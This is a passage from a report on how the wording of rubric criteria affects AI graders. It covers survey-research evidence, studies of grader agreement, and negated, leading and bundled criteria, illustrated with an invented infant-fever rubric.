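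All the interviewers had studied the official definitions. One group read each question exactly as written. If a respondent asked what it meant, these interviewers repeated it or left the interpretation to the respondent. The other group read the same words but could then explain them whenever a respondent seemed to need help.

| | Question read verbatim | Interviewer free to explain |
|---|---|---|
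| Correct answers, simple cases | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| Correct answers, complicated cases | 28% | 87% |
| Median length of interview | 3.4 minutes | 11.5 minutes |

Conrad and Schober point out in *Conversational Interviewing and Data Quality* that the extra time gains nothing if respondents' situations are almost always typical, but that survey designers rarely know in advance whether they are.

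Schober, Conrad and Fricker (2004), in *Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews*, added three groups of interviewers with less freedom. Some could explain only on request, and some had to read out the official definition. Respondents' accuracy in complicated cases was between that of the two original groups. An explanation helped only if it covered the case at hand, so a longer criterion is not necessarily clearer. In 46 complicated cases where interviewers gave accurate but irrelevant parts of a definition, respondents were right 33% of the time, compared with 27% when they heard no explanation.

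Respondents who could ask for help did so in only 47% of complicated cases, which means many either did not notice the problem or did not want to ask. An AI grader normally has nobody to ask, so the author of a criterion has to anticipate the difficult cases.

Conrad and Schober (2000), in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, repeated the comparison with 227 people who answered about their own lives. Everyone had a verbatim interview first. About a week later, a different interviewer asked the same ten questions, verbatim for 118 people and with explanations for the other 109. Answers changed 11% of the time in the verbatim group and 22% of the time in the group given explanations, so verbatim interviewing was more consistent, but it was less accurate. When people listed the purchases behind their answers, 57% of the purchases from the second verbatim interviews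 fitted the official definitions, compared with 95% from the interviews with explanations. One person had counted a sister at college among the five people living at home, and changed the answer to four after hearing that students living away did not count.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers could check only the purchases people reported, not those they wrongly left out. The interviewers who could explain the questions also encouraged people to ask about anything unclear, which may have contributed to the improvement.

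A better question could replace an explanation when most misunderstandings concern only a few points. For moving expenses, 94% of the misunderstandings came from people counting their own travel costs or the rental of a truck, whereas the survey meant only professional movers. One extra phrase might have prevented most of these mistakes. For household furniture, the misunderstandings involved 23 of the 26 parts of the definition, too many to fit into a spoken question. An AI grader can read a much longer definition than a person can follow over the telephone, so this limit may matter less for rubrics.

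Survey designers have worried that if interviewers explain questions in their own words, the results will depend on the interviewer. *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?* (West, Conrad and colleagues, 2018) found that such explanations led to better answers without substantially increasing differences between interviewers.

### Detailed instructions for a medical checklist

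RoB 2 is a checklist for judging whether flaws in a clinical trial could have biased its result. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, recommends it for new reviews. Raters answer "signalling questions" in five areas, such as randomisation and missing data, and then give an overall judgment.

In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020) had four raters apply RoB 2 to the main outcome of 70 randomly selected trials. Agreement on the overall judgment was low (Fleiss' kappa 0.16, 95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.24). By area, kappa ranged from 0.04 for some judgments about departures from the planned treatment to 0.45 for randomisation. The difficulties included the wording of the signalling questions, new terminology and the raters' limited knowledge of the trials' subjects.

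The second study, *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)* (Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues, 2022), was narrower. Four raters assessed 16 trials from a single review of cannabis as a treatment for multiple sclerosis. On the first five trials, their kappa for the overall judgment was −0.15, slightly worse than chance. They then wrote instructions for answering the signalling questions in this review. Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues report in *Reliability and applicability of RoB 2* that the instructions took account of the types of outcome and the clinical context.

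| | Kappa for the overall judgment |
|---|---|
| First five trials, before the instructions | −0.15 |
| First five trials, with the instructions | 0.11 |
| Other 11 trials, with the instructions | 0.42 |

The average time per trial fell from 168.5 to 41 minutes, although the trial run and the writing had taken about 40 hours.

The rise in kappa from −0.15 to 0.42 may overstate the effect of the instructions. The two values come from different trials, and the raters had gained practice by the time they reached the last 11. There was no comparison group that practised without the instructions. On the five trials that the raters assessed twice, kappa reached only 0.11, and a coefficient from so few trials is very uncertain.

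All these coefficients measure consistency. There was no answer key for a trial's true risk of bias, so the raters may have agreed more because they now made the same mistake. Schober and Conrad could measure accuracy because the survey agencies had already decided what counted as furniture or a job, whereas the RoB 2 raters had to write the missing rules themselves.

### Rewriting the criteria that divide AI graders

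CalibratedRubric, described earlier, discards criteria on which AI graders disagree. Han and Kim instead had a language model rewrite such criteria, without using human labels to choose or edit them. They used three datasets that already had human ratings: news summaries (SummEval), HealthBench answers, and chatbot replies (USR).

The procedure had four steps:

1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, divided the SummEval and USR rubrics into short clauses. Together with HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, this made 75 clauses.
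2. Five AI graders applied the clauses to a fifth of the data. For each clause, the researchers calculated how often pairs of graders gave different verdicts. If three graders pass an answer and two fail it, six of the ten possible pairs differ.
3. The researchers selected the most contested clauses for each quality being rated, up to half of the clauses and never more than five.
4. The editor rewrote each selected clause once, after seeing the answers that had divided the graders and the graders' reasons. Where possible, the new clause came with examples of answers that all five graders had passed and others that all five had failed.

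Edits that add examples might raise agreement no matter which clauses they change. Han and Kim therefore made a control rubric by applying the same editing procedure to an equal number of clauses, chosen at random from those they had not selected. The editor changed 23 clauses in both the edited rubric and the control. The five graders then scored the rest of the data with six versions of the rubric, including the original, the edited version and the control. The experiment took 129,770 grading requests in total.

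Han and Kim decided in advance to count a change in Krippendorff's alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero. The table shows the changes, with their intervals in brackets. The last column uses a different statistic for each dataset, so its rows are not comparable.

| Dataset | Agreement among graders, edited minus original | Agreement among graders, edited minus control | Agreement with people, edited minus original |
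|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | 0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | 0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | 0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | 0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | 0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On SummEval, the edited rubric raised agreement among the graders, but the control did not. The graders' disagreements were therefore a useful guide to which clauses they read differently. Their agreement with the experts did not detectably change. Han and Kim did not test for equivalence, and the interval runs from a loss of 0.037 to a gain of 0.021, so the rewriting may have had a small effect in either direction, but a large gain is unlikely.

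On HealthBench and USR, rewriting met neither the preset criterion for agreement among graders nor the one for agreement with people. The fall of 0.023 on HealthBench was not statistically significant after correction for the nine comparisons in the table. HealthBench was also a weak test, because the editor rewrote only five of its 34 rubric criteria, and these applied to 15% of the graded cases. Alpha on those cases would have had to rise by about 0.33 to raise overall alpha by 0.05.

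Han and Kim suggest that the editor had no information about which reading the human raters had used, so it could write a clause that all the graders understood in the same way but that didn't match the raters' reading. The examples had the same weakness, since they relied on the graders' verdicts. Consistent with this explanation, agreement with people was slightly lower with the edited rubric than with the control on all three datasets (by 0.022, 0.007 and 0.012), though each interval included zero. But nobody tested the explanation directly by comparing the rewritten clauses with what the human raters had understood. Noise in the human ratings could also have hidden a small gain.

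The choice of models also limits the result. The editor was a Claude model, as were three of the five graders, so it may have favoured wording that Claude models interpret consistently. The other two graders were small models from OpenAI and Google. Han and Kim recorded their hypotheses under version control before the evaluation, but not in an external registry.

The rewriting also did not make every grader more consistent. On SummEval, repeated runs of the two small models from OpenAI and Google differed less often with the edited rubric, but repeated runs differed more often for Claude Opus 5.5 (11.3% of the time, up from 8.6%) and Claude Sonnet 5.5 (9.2%, up from 6.2%).

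Besides unclear clauses, negation and the grading prompt were sources of error. In preliminary checks, two graders gave inverted verdicts on a negated criterion. On HealthBench, agreement with physicians was 0.062 lower with OpenAI's official grading prompt than with Han and Kim's own, a larger difference than any rewriting of the criteria produced.

### Adding examples and adding detail

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested two other kinds of edit. Its benchmark has 2,593 human-written criteria for grading long reports by AI research assistants, many with short examples in brackets. The researchers removed the examples in one version and had a language model expand each criterion to about 100 words in another. The table shows the AI grader's agreement with human experts on yes-or-no verdicts, measured by macro F1.

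| Reports written by | Examples removed | Original criteria | Expanded by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |
| Gemini | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| OpenAI | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |

The examples raised agreement by 0.01 to 0.03. The expansion lowered it by 0.19 to 0.22, close to the 0.5 that coin flips would give if reports met half of the criteria.

Sharma and colleagues think that the expansion probably changed the criteria's meaning and emphasis. This is plausible because the model was told to add any missing information as well as clarify vague terms. For example, the original criterion might be "Mentions the running costs of an electric car", while the expanded one also requires electricity prices, tyre wear and insurance. A report that covers only the cost of charging meets the first but may fail the second. If the experts had judged the report by the original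 criterion, a grader that applied the expanded one perfectly would disagree with them. The fall in agreement may therefore come from stricter or different criteria rather than from the grader misapplying them.

Besides clarifying the wording, the examples may have helped by acting as a partial answer key, because the grading prompt told the grader that the example lists contained correct answers. Their benefit was small, and the comparison has no confidence intervals. However, *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) also found that examples and added context raised AI graders' agreement with people, while more complex rubrics tended to lower it.

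Rewriting by a language model does not always do harm. In another of Han and Kim's versions, the model was told to rewrite the whole rubric without adding requirements, and agreement with people changed by less than 0.01 on every dataset. The harm in *ResearchRubrics* may therefore have come from the added content, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

### Two clear versions of criterion 1

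The first criterion in the fever rubric, "Gives appropriate advice about urgency", could become either of these:

- **Version A:** "Tells the parent to take the baby straight to an emergency department."
- **Version B:** "Tells the parent to ring a doctor or nurse advice line now, before going anywhere."

Both versions are clear, and a developer could defend either. A reply that meets version A gets the baby to a hospital sooner, while one that meets version B lets a professional decide where the family should go. Suppose several graders apply both versions to 100 replies, and the physicians who wrote the original criterion judge the same replies.

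| Reply | Number | Version A | Version B | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Go to an emergency department at once" | 40 | Met | Not met | Met |
| "Ring your doctor now, before you go anywhere" | 40 | Not met | Met | Met |
| "Book an appointment for tomorrow" | 20 | Not met | Not met | Not met |

Graders who use version A can agree with each other on all 100 replies, a kappa of 1, and so can graders who use version B. But the two versions produce opposite verdicts on 80 replies. In this invented case, the physicians accept both kinds of immediate help, so each version matches their verdicts on only 60 replies, a kappa of 0.29. A third version, "Tells the parent to get medical help now, by phone or in person", would match them on all 100. Graders agree perfectly with each other under all three versions, so the developer can't use that agreement to choose between them.

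When a criterion is vague, an AI grader has to pick one interpretation to apply it. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a rubric that OpenAI proposed for detecting political bias, which uses terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" that political traditions understand differently. Rewriting the criterion to state the chosen interpretation lets people see and check that choice.

### What a few human labels add

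Human labels can show which reading people had in mind. They are most useful for answers on which the possible readings lead to different verdicts. In the fever example, a physician's verdict on "Book an appointment for tomorrow" would not help, because all three versions reject that reply. Verdicts on the other two replies would identify the right version:

| "Go to an emergency department at once" | "Ring your doctor now, before you go anywhere" | Matching version |
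|---|---|---|
| Met | Not met | A |
| Not met | Met | B |
| Met | Met | The third version |

Han and Kim recommend using disagreement among AI graders to find ambiguous criteria, then using either a small set of human labels or the human raters' original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean.

A few labels can be enough to choose between readings. If each physician's verdict on a reply matches the intended reading 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority of five physicians will be right 94% of the time and the majority of nine 98% of the time. Measuring whether a rewrite has improved a whole rubric takes far more labels. Han and Kim had expert ratings of 320 summaries on four qualities, and their interval for the change in agreement was still 0.058 wide. The developer should also test the chosen version on new labels, because it will tend to look better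 than it is on the labels used to select it.

Two studies suggest that human judgments can improve a rubric, but not reliably. In *PReMISE* (2026), using data on human preferences to select rubrics raised AI graders' average accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6% across four sources of rubrics, three graders and two prompts. In *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise* (2025), language models revised essay rubrics using essays that people had scored. Agreement with human scores improved for four of the five models on one set of essays, but for only two on another.

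Labels help less when the physicians disagree. If half accept only the emergency department and half accept only a phone call, collecting more verdicts will not reveal a single intended reading, so the developer has to decide which replies the rubric should reward.

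## Leading, one-sided and negated wording

A criterion can have a single clear meaning and still push graders towards one verdict. The invented criteria below illustrate four ways this can happen.

| Mechanism | Criterion | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Presupposition | "Corrects the user's mistake about the dose" | The grader takes for granted that the user made a mistake |
| Loaded term | "Lectures the user about smoking" | The grader judges the advice more harshly than it would under "advises" |
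| Acquiescence | "Agree or disagree: the answer is well organised" | The grader agrees with whatever the criterion states |
| Negation | "Does not leave out the side effects" | The grader finds the right evidence but returns the opposite verdict |

Criterion 2 in the fever rubric, "Rightly avoids unsafe reassurance", has three possible problems. "Rightly" presupposes that the reply did well, "unsafe" is loaded, and "avoids" makes the requirement negative.

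### Slanted questions in human research

In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer tested how changing one verb in a question affected the answers. Students watched films of car accidents. Those asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other estimated 40.8 miles per hour on average, while those whose question used "contacted" estimated 31.8. In a second experiment, students returned a week later and were asked whether they had seen any broken glass. The film showed none, but 32% of the students who had read "smashed into" said yes, compared with 14% of those who had read "hit".

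A year later, Loftus and Guido Zanni showed that a single article can introduce a presupposition. Asking "Did you see *the* broken headlight?" implies that there was one. When the object had not been in the film, 15% of people said yes to questions with "the" and 7% to questions with "a". These experiments depended partly on memory, which should matter less for an AI grader because it has the answer in front of it. A slanted word could still affect how the grader interprets the answer.

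The best-known pair of loaded words in survey research is "forbid" and "allow". In 1941, Donald Rugg reported that 62% of Americans said the country should not allow public speeches against democracy, while 46% of a comparable sample said it should forbid them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s and described the results in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). Americans had become more tolerant, but the gap remained. In 1974, about 44% would not allow such speeches and 28% would forbid them.

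Bregje Holleman's 1999 meta-analysis found this asymmetry on average, though its size varied a lot between questions. In related work, Holleman concluded that both verbs bring the same opinion to mind, but people translate it into "yes" or "no" differently. Saying yes to "forbid" sounds extreme, so people with moderate views tend to say no. The problem therefore arises when people choose a response, which is one of Tourangeau's four steps. A rubric could have a similar problem if a grader required stronger evidence for "forbids alcohol" than for "does not allow alcohol".

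### Acquiescence and reverse-worded items

Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. In another of Schuman and Presser's experiments, about 60% of people agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime. About 57% of a comparable sample agreed with the reverse, that social conditions were more to blame than individuals. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate that the effect is about 10% in people.

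One remedy is to name the possible answers. A survey can ask people to rate their health from "excellent" to "very bad" instead of asking whether they agree that it is excellent. This also removes an ambiguity, because someone who disagrees that their health is excellent might think it is good or terrible. Willem Saris and colleagues (2010) compared the two formats using European Social Survey data and found that questions with named options gave better measurements than agree/disagree questions. A yes-or-no criterion resembles the agree/disagree format, since the grader reads a statement and decides whether it holds.

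Another remedy is to reverse half of the items. Suppose a share $q$ of answers really meets a criterion, and a grader says yes too often by the same amount, $L$, however the criterion is worded. The shares of yes verdicts for the criterion and for its exact opposite are then

$$p = q + L \qquad \text{and} \qquad p' = (1 - q) + L$$

Adding the two equations gives $L = (p + p' - 1)/2$, and subtracting them gives $q = (p - p' + 1)/2$. If a grader outputs yes for 80% of answers under the original criterion and 40% under its opposite, its lean towards yes is 10 percentage points and the corrected share is 70%.

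The argument against reversal is that people misread negated items. Neal Schmitt and Daniel Stults showed in a 1985 simulation that if just 10% of respondents overlook the reversal, the reversed items can appear to measure a separate trait. Misreading also makes the correction inaccurate. If 70% of answers meet the criterion and a grader with no lean misreads the reversed version 10% of the time, it marks 34% of answers "yes" on that version instead of 30%. The formulas then give a lean of 2 points that doesn't exist and a corrected share of 68% instead of 70%.

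Reversal is therefore useful for testing a grader but risky in a working rubric. The test also needs care. *JudgeSense* withdrew an earlier version of its benchmark, partly because one instruction reversed the meaning of the answers, which inflated the measured disagreement for every grader.

### Survey biases in language models

*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation on reworded opinion questions. Six models became significantly more likely to choose an option when the question suggested it with a phrase such as "Wouldn't you agree". People are more willing to "not allow" something than to "forbid" it, but only one model showed this pattern, and three showed the reverse. Misspellings, which hardly affect people's answers, changed every model's answers. Tjuatja and colleagues concluded that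 the models generally did not reproduce human biases.

Their forbid/allow test was imperfect because some pairs were not true opposites. One version of a question was whether it is good for US colleges to accept international students, and the other was whether to forbid colleges from accepting them. Someone could reasonably answer no to both.

Braun's experiment was larger, with 37,975 question variations. It was also closer to grading, because each question came with a text and had a correct answer. Five models classified legal texts in English, German and Polish. In the neutral version, they chose between two labels, such as "valid" and "void". In other versions, Braun turned the first label into a statement and asked the models whether it was true, or whether they agreed or disagreed with it. The table shows how often the models rejected the first label in English.

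| Model | Choice of two labels | "Is this clause valid?" | "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 41% | 59% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 62% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12% | 29% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 63% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 57% |

The yes-or-no question produced more rejections from every model, the opposite of acquiescence. Braun concludes that models lean towards the word "no" in English whatever it means, but a tendency to reject the label fits the results better. In the last column, a model had to answer "yes" to reject the label, and all five did so more often than they had rejected it in the neutral version.

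This tendency made some models more accurate on the yes-or-no question, because they had accepted too many statements in the neutral version. The German and Polish results showed no consistent pattern. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that models answer negatively more often on yes-or-no questions than on multiple-choice questions about the same knowledge.

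Some newer models lean towards "yes" and others towards "no". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) asked 29 models whether conclusions followed from premises such as "Savir is probably going to be at the party". It measured bias as accuracy on questions where "yes" was correct minus accuracy where "no" was correct. Bias ranged from −0.66 for a small Gemma 4 model to +0.84 for the smallest Qwen 3 model. Claude Opus 4.7 leaned towards "no" (−0.25) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly towards "yes" (+0.10). The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the models might do better in normal use.

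The form of the negation mattered even more for some models. Sonnet 4.6 answered yes to 23.5% of questions that used "incorrect" or "invalid" and 84.5% of those that used "not correct" or "not valid". Its accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%. But as Hasan and colleagues note, "Is it not correct that...?" can also be a request for confirmation, to which "yes" means that the statement is correct. Sonnet may have interpreted the question consistently, but in a way that didn't match the answer key.

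These studies show that yes-or-no wording can shift a model's responses to opinion surveys and logic questions. Checking an answer against a criterion is a different task, so developers can't use these results to predict whether a particular grader will lean towards "met" or "not met".

### Opposite questions for AI graders

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, tested graders more directly. They asked 14 models opposite questions about the same texts, such as whether a text was toxic and whether it was non-toxic. A consistent grader should answer yes to one question and no to the other. The other tasks covered truthfulness, grammar and whether a reply gave usable help with a prohibited goal.

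GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 contradicted themselves least, on an average of 5.7% and 5.8% of texts. The rate was 7.9% for Llama 3.3 70B, 16.7% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 66% for Llama 3.2 1B. Guessing would give 50%. An average can hide a serious failure on one task. For example, Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 4.3% of grammar judgments but 70.9% of toxicity judgments.

Llama models answered yes somewhat more often than the average of the 14 graders, and OpenAI's models somewhat less often. These leans were at most 2.4 percentage points, so most graders' contradictions went in both directions and largely cancelled out. A grader with a small overall lean can therefore still contradict itself often. The questions covered broad properties such as toxicity, and graders might do better or worse on specific rubric criteria.

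In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) wrote 12 criteria for a helper in an emotional-support conversation, each in an affirmative and a negated form with the same meaning. Six low-cost models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google applied them to 60 dialogues and 144 short constructed cases. The models changed their verdict between the two forms 12.1% of the time when the rubric was in English and 14.1% when it was in Korean. When the two verdicts differ, at least one is wrong, so at least 6% of the verdicts with English rubrics were errors.

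Negation also made graders from different companies disagree more. On the constructed cases with English rubrics, their average kappa was 0.89 for affirmative criteria and 0.78 for negated ones. With Korean rubrics, it fell from 0.83 to 0.51. Giving each criterion one example that met it and one that violated it raised kappa on the negated criteria to 0.85 in English and 0.56 in Korean.

A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, was much more consistent. On the constructed cases, it changed its verdict 0% of the time with English rubrics and 3.5% with Korean ones. Han and Kim couldn't tell whether this was because of the model's size or because it reasoned before answering, which the other models did little or not at all. The study had no human labels, and a Claude model wrote all the criteria, which may have helped the Claude graders.

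A grader can also accept too many answers for reasons unrelated to wording. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) describes an "agreeableness bias" in which graders recognise correct outputs but often accept wrong ones. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which graders rejected fewer than 25% of wrong outputs. Such graders may be missing the errors. A developer can distinguish this from acquiescence by reversing the criterion. A grader that misses an error should answer no to "Contains a factual error", whereas an acquiescent grader would tend to answer yes.

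### Correct explanation, wrong verdict

The clearest example of a negation error comes from checks Han and Kim ran before their experiment on rewriting criteria. One of HealthBench's consensus criteria, which they labelled C31, applies to conversations where the model already has enough information. A response fails the criterion's first step if it asks follow-up questions to get more context, and the second if it states what further information would help. The grader should return "met" only if the response passes both steps.

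In the test case, a user said that a clinic's directory listed Desk Azure for collecting a printed visit summary, and asked where to collect it. The bad response only asked which desk the directory named and what the user was collecting. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that these were follow-up questions, so the response failed the first step, but it then returned "met", adding in brackets "meaning it fails the rubric requirement". GPT-6 Luna, at its lowest reasoning setting, also passed the response but gave no explanation.

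HealthBench's grading prompt may have contributed to Haiku's mistake. Some HealthBench criteria describe faults, which are "met" when the fault is present. The prompt, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reproduces, tells the grader to return whether an undesirable criterion is met, "and not whether the response is good or not". C31 also mentions undesirable behaviour, but it is "met" when the fault is absent. Haiku's remark in brackets would make sense if it had applied the rule for faults. *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, explains that rule several times in its grading prompt, presumably because its designers expected graders to confuse the two meanings of "met".

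Haiku made a similar error in the study of support conversations. One negated criterion was "the counselor does not finish the final turn without summarizing". When the rubric was in Korean, Haiku wrote that the counsellor had summarised the conversation but marked the criterion as violated. In both cases the explanation described the evidence correctly, so a developer could catch the error by comparing the explanation with the verdict, but not by reading the explanation alone.

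These are single cases, and C31's test conversation was artificial, so they show how a verdict can be inverted but not how often this happens. C31 would be easier to apply if it described one observable behaviour: "Answers the user's question without asking for more information".

### Predicting verdicts from the criterion alone

More generally, a criterion's wording might determine the verdict whatever the answer contains. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Anshul Bagaria and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 7B grade four models' answers to HealthBench conversations. They then trained a small classifier to predict Qwen's verdicts from the text of each criterion alone. Averaged over "met" and "not met" verdicts, the classifier was right 80% to 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also did better than chance on criteria from *ResearchRubrics*. Words such as "not" and "fail" were more common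 in criteria that the grader marked as not met.

This result doesn't show that the grader was biased, because criteria differ in difficulty. Most answers will meet "Recommends seeing a doctor" and few will meet "Gives the correct dose for a child of 12 kg", so even a perfect grader's verdicts would be partly predictable from the wording of the criteria. Most answers don't contain the faults that penalty criteria describe, which could explain why criteria with words such as "not" and "fail" are more often marked "not met". The recurring consensus criteria may also have made the verdicts easier to predict, if the same sentences appeared in both the training and test data.

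Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge this explanation and reply with two experiments that hold difficulty constant. In the first, another model wrote one answer that met a criterion and one that violated it, and Qwen graded both. Qwen graded both answers correctly in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. The table compares all four outcomes with those expected from a grader that judges each answer independently and is right 60% of the time, Qwen's overall accuracy here.

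| Verdicts on the two answers | Observed | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 37.7% | 36% |
| Both wrong | 17.8% | 16% |
| "Met" for both | 21.7% | 24% |
| "Not met" for both | 22.7% | 24% |

Qwen gave both answers the same verdict in 44% of pairs, slightly less than the expected 48%. If the wording had determined the verdicts, this share would have been unusually high. The experiment therefore shows that the grader was inaccurate or that the test answers were poor, but not that the criterion's wording was responsible.

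In the second experiment, described earlier, reversing the criterion usually left the verdict unchanged. Qwen marked the answer as failing both versions in 82.4% of cases for answers by Gemma and 64.7% for answers by Llama, and as meeting both in only 0.8% and 3.1%. An acquiescent grader would have produced the opposite pattern. Qwen may have leaned towards rejection, or many answers may really have failed both versions.

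The grader's size also limits how far these results generalize. Qwen 2.5 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, contradicted itself about three times as often as GPT-5 in Hwang and colleagues' tests. The results matter for developers who use a small grader, but current large models might do much better.

### Repairing criterion 2

There is little direct evidence on the effect of leading criteria. The experiments on AI graders negated a question or reversed a criterion, but none added a word such as "rightly" to a neutral criterion to see whether more answers passed. *FramingQA* (2026) did something similar by varying the assumptions built into questions about law, medicine, finance and robotics, but the models it tests answer the questions rather than grade answers. The case for removing leading words from a rubric therefore rests mainly on research with people. A rubric loses little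 without these words, because "rightly" doesn't describe what the grader should look for.

Deleting "rightly" from "Rightly avoids unsafe reassurance" leaves a loaded term and a negative requirement. A developer could replace the criterion with one of these:

- **Required statement (3 points):** "Tells the parent that the baby needs medical assessment even if the baby seems well."
- **Fault (−3 points):** "Tells the parent that it is safe to wait and watch the baby at home."

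| Reply | Original, read literally | Required statement | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go to an emergency department at once" | Met | Not met | Not met |
| "See a doctor today, even if the baby seems well" | Met | Met | Not met |
| "This is probably nothing, so watch the baby at home" | Not met | Not met | Met |
| "Fevers can have many causes" | Met | Not met | Not met |

The original criterion also gives the last reply 3 points for not reassuring the parent, even though that reply is useless. The required statement fixes this but demands more than the original did, so the first reply loses 3 points despite giving safe advice. The statement also overlaps with criteria 4 and 5, which already reward sending the family to get help. The fault is closer to what the original criterion was meant to catch and is worded without negation. With the fault, the rubric would have 17 positive points instead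 of 20, and the reply that sends the baby to an emergency department would score 13 of 17, or 0.76, instead of 0.80.

A third possibility is to name the answer options, as Saris and colleagues advise. The criterion could be "What does the reply tell the parent about waiting at home?", with the options "that it is safe", "that it is unsafe" and "nothing". The scoring program would subtract 3 points for the first option. The grader would only have to report what the reply contains, so it could not make the mistake that Haiku made with C31. However, Braun found that switching from yes-or-no questions to named options can itself shift a model's answers in either direction relative to the truth, so the developer should check this version against physicians' verdicts too.

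## Criteria that bundle several requirements

Criterion 3 in the fever rubric, "Asks how the temperature was taken and whether the baby is feeding", contains two requirements but allows only one verdict. If a reply asks about feeding but not how the temperature was taken, one grader may withhold the points because half is missing, while another may award them because the reply asked something useful. Survey researchers call such questions double-barrelled and have warned against them for more than half a century.

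### One answer to two questions

*Question Wording* (Lenzner and Menold, 2016), a guide for survey designers, gives the example of asking people how far they agree that the state must guarantee a good livelihood in sickness, need, unemployment and old age. People who want this for the sick but not for the unemployed have no correct answer, and if they choose one anyway, the researcher can't tell which part it refers to.

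The guide suggests three ways to fix such a question. The designer can ask about only one case or ask a separate yes-or-no question about each. If the details don't matter, the designer can ask about the general idea of support for people with low incomes and give unemployment and old age as examples.

In *Double Barreled Questions*, Menold (2020) reports two randomised experiments that compared double-barrelled questions with versions that kept only one of the two subjects. Average answers differed between the versions, and statistical tests indicated that the versions did not measure the same thing on the same scale. At least one of the single-subject versions had higher validity. Respondents had more to consider in the double-barrelled questions but spent no longer on them, and sometimes less time. Menold concludes that people may answer one part and ignore the other. *On the Relationship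 Between Item Stem Formulation and Criterion Validity* (2021) also found, in an experiment, that putting two subjects in a question can change how well the answers relate to an outside measure.

Bundling requirements may do little harm when they are similar. The best evidence is *Don't Keep It Too Simple*, an experiment with a 60-item personality questionnaire. About half of the items combine two similar descriptions, such as "Can be cold and uncaring". The researchers cut 29 items to one description, simplified the language of another 26, and compared the two versions among 2,234 people. Average reliability was 0.86 for the original and 0.85 for the simplified version, and both predicted life satisfaction, health and income about equally well. The original items matched the intended personality traits better, perhaps because "cold" alone is vaguer than "cold and uncaring". But the experiment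 did not compare similar descriptions with dissimilar ones, so it can't show that similarity explains the good result.

Bundling requirements in a rubric criterion is a problem when replies can easily meet one without the other. Nearly every polite reply is also courteous, so graders have little to disagree about when a criterion combines the two. But a reply can easily ask about feeding without asking about the thermometer. *From Structure to Validity* (2026), which describes a method for generating rubrics, uses a similar test, under which an atomic criterion contains "exactly one independently fail-able requirement".

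### The arithmetic of splitting

An author can remove the ambiguity without splitting the criterion by stating whether an answer needs "at least one of" the parts or "all of" them. Each answer then has a correct verdict, but the choice of rule greatly affects the score. The table shows the points for a criterion worth $P$ points with four parts, and for four separate criteria worth $P/4$ each.

| Parts met | "At least one of" | "All of" | Four separate criteria |
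|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | $P$ | 0 | $P/4$ |
| 2 | $P$ | 0 | $P/2$ |
| 3 | $P$ | 0 | $3P/4$ |
| 4 | $P$ | $P$ | $P$ |

If an "at least one of" criterion is split, an answer that meets one part therefore loses $3P/4$ points. If an "all of" criterion is split, an answer that meets three parts earns $3P/4$ points instead of none. Answers that meet none or all of the parts score the same either way.

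The rule for combining the parts also determines how hard the criterion is to meet, which is called its difficulty in item response theory. If a criterion has four parts and an answer has an independent 50% chance of meeting each, the answer earns $P$ about 94% of the time under "at least one of" and 6% of the time under "all of". If $P$ is split among four separate criteria instead, the answer earns $P/2$ on average.

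Splitting a penalty changes scores in the opposite direction. Suppose a criterion deducts $P$ points if a reply contains at least one of four faults. A reply with one fault loses $P$ before splitting and $P/4$ afterwards, so its score rises by $3P/4$. If the deduction requires all four faults, a reply with three of them loses nothing before splitting and $3P/4$ afterwards.

| Effect of splitting on the score | Points awarded | Points deducted |
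|---|---|---|
| "At least one of" | Falls | Rises |
| "All of" | Rises | Falls |

### Splitting criteria in medical benchmarks

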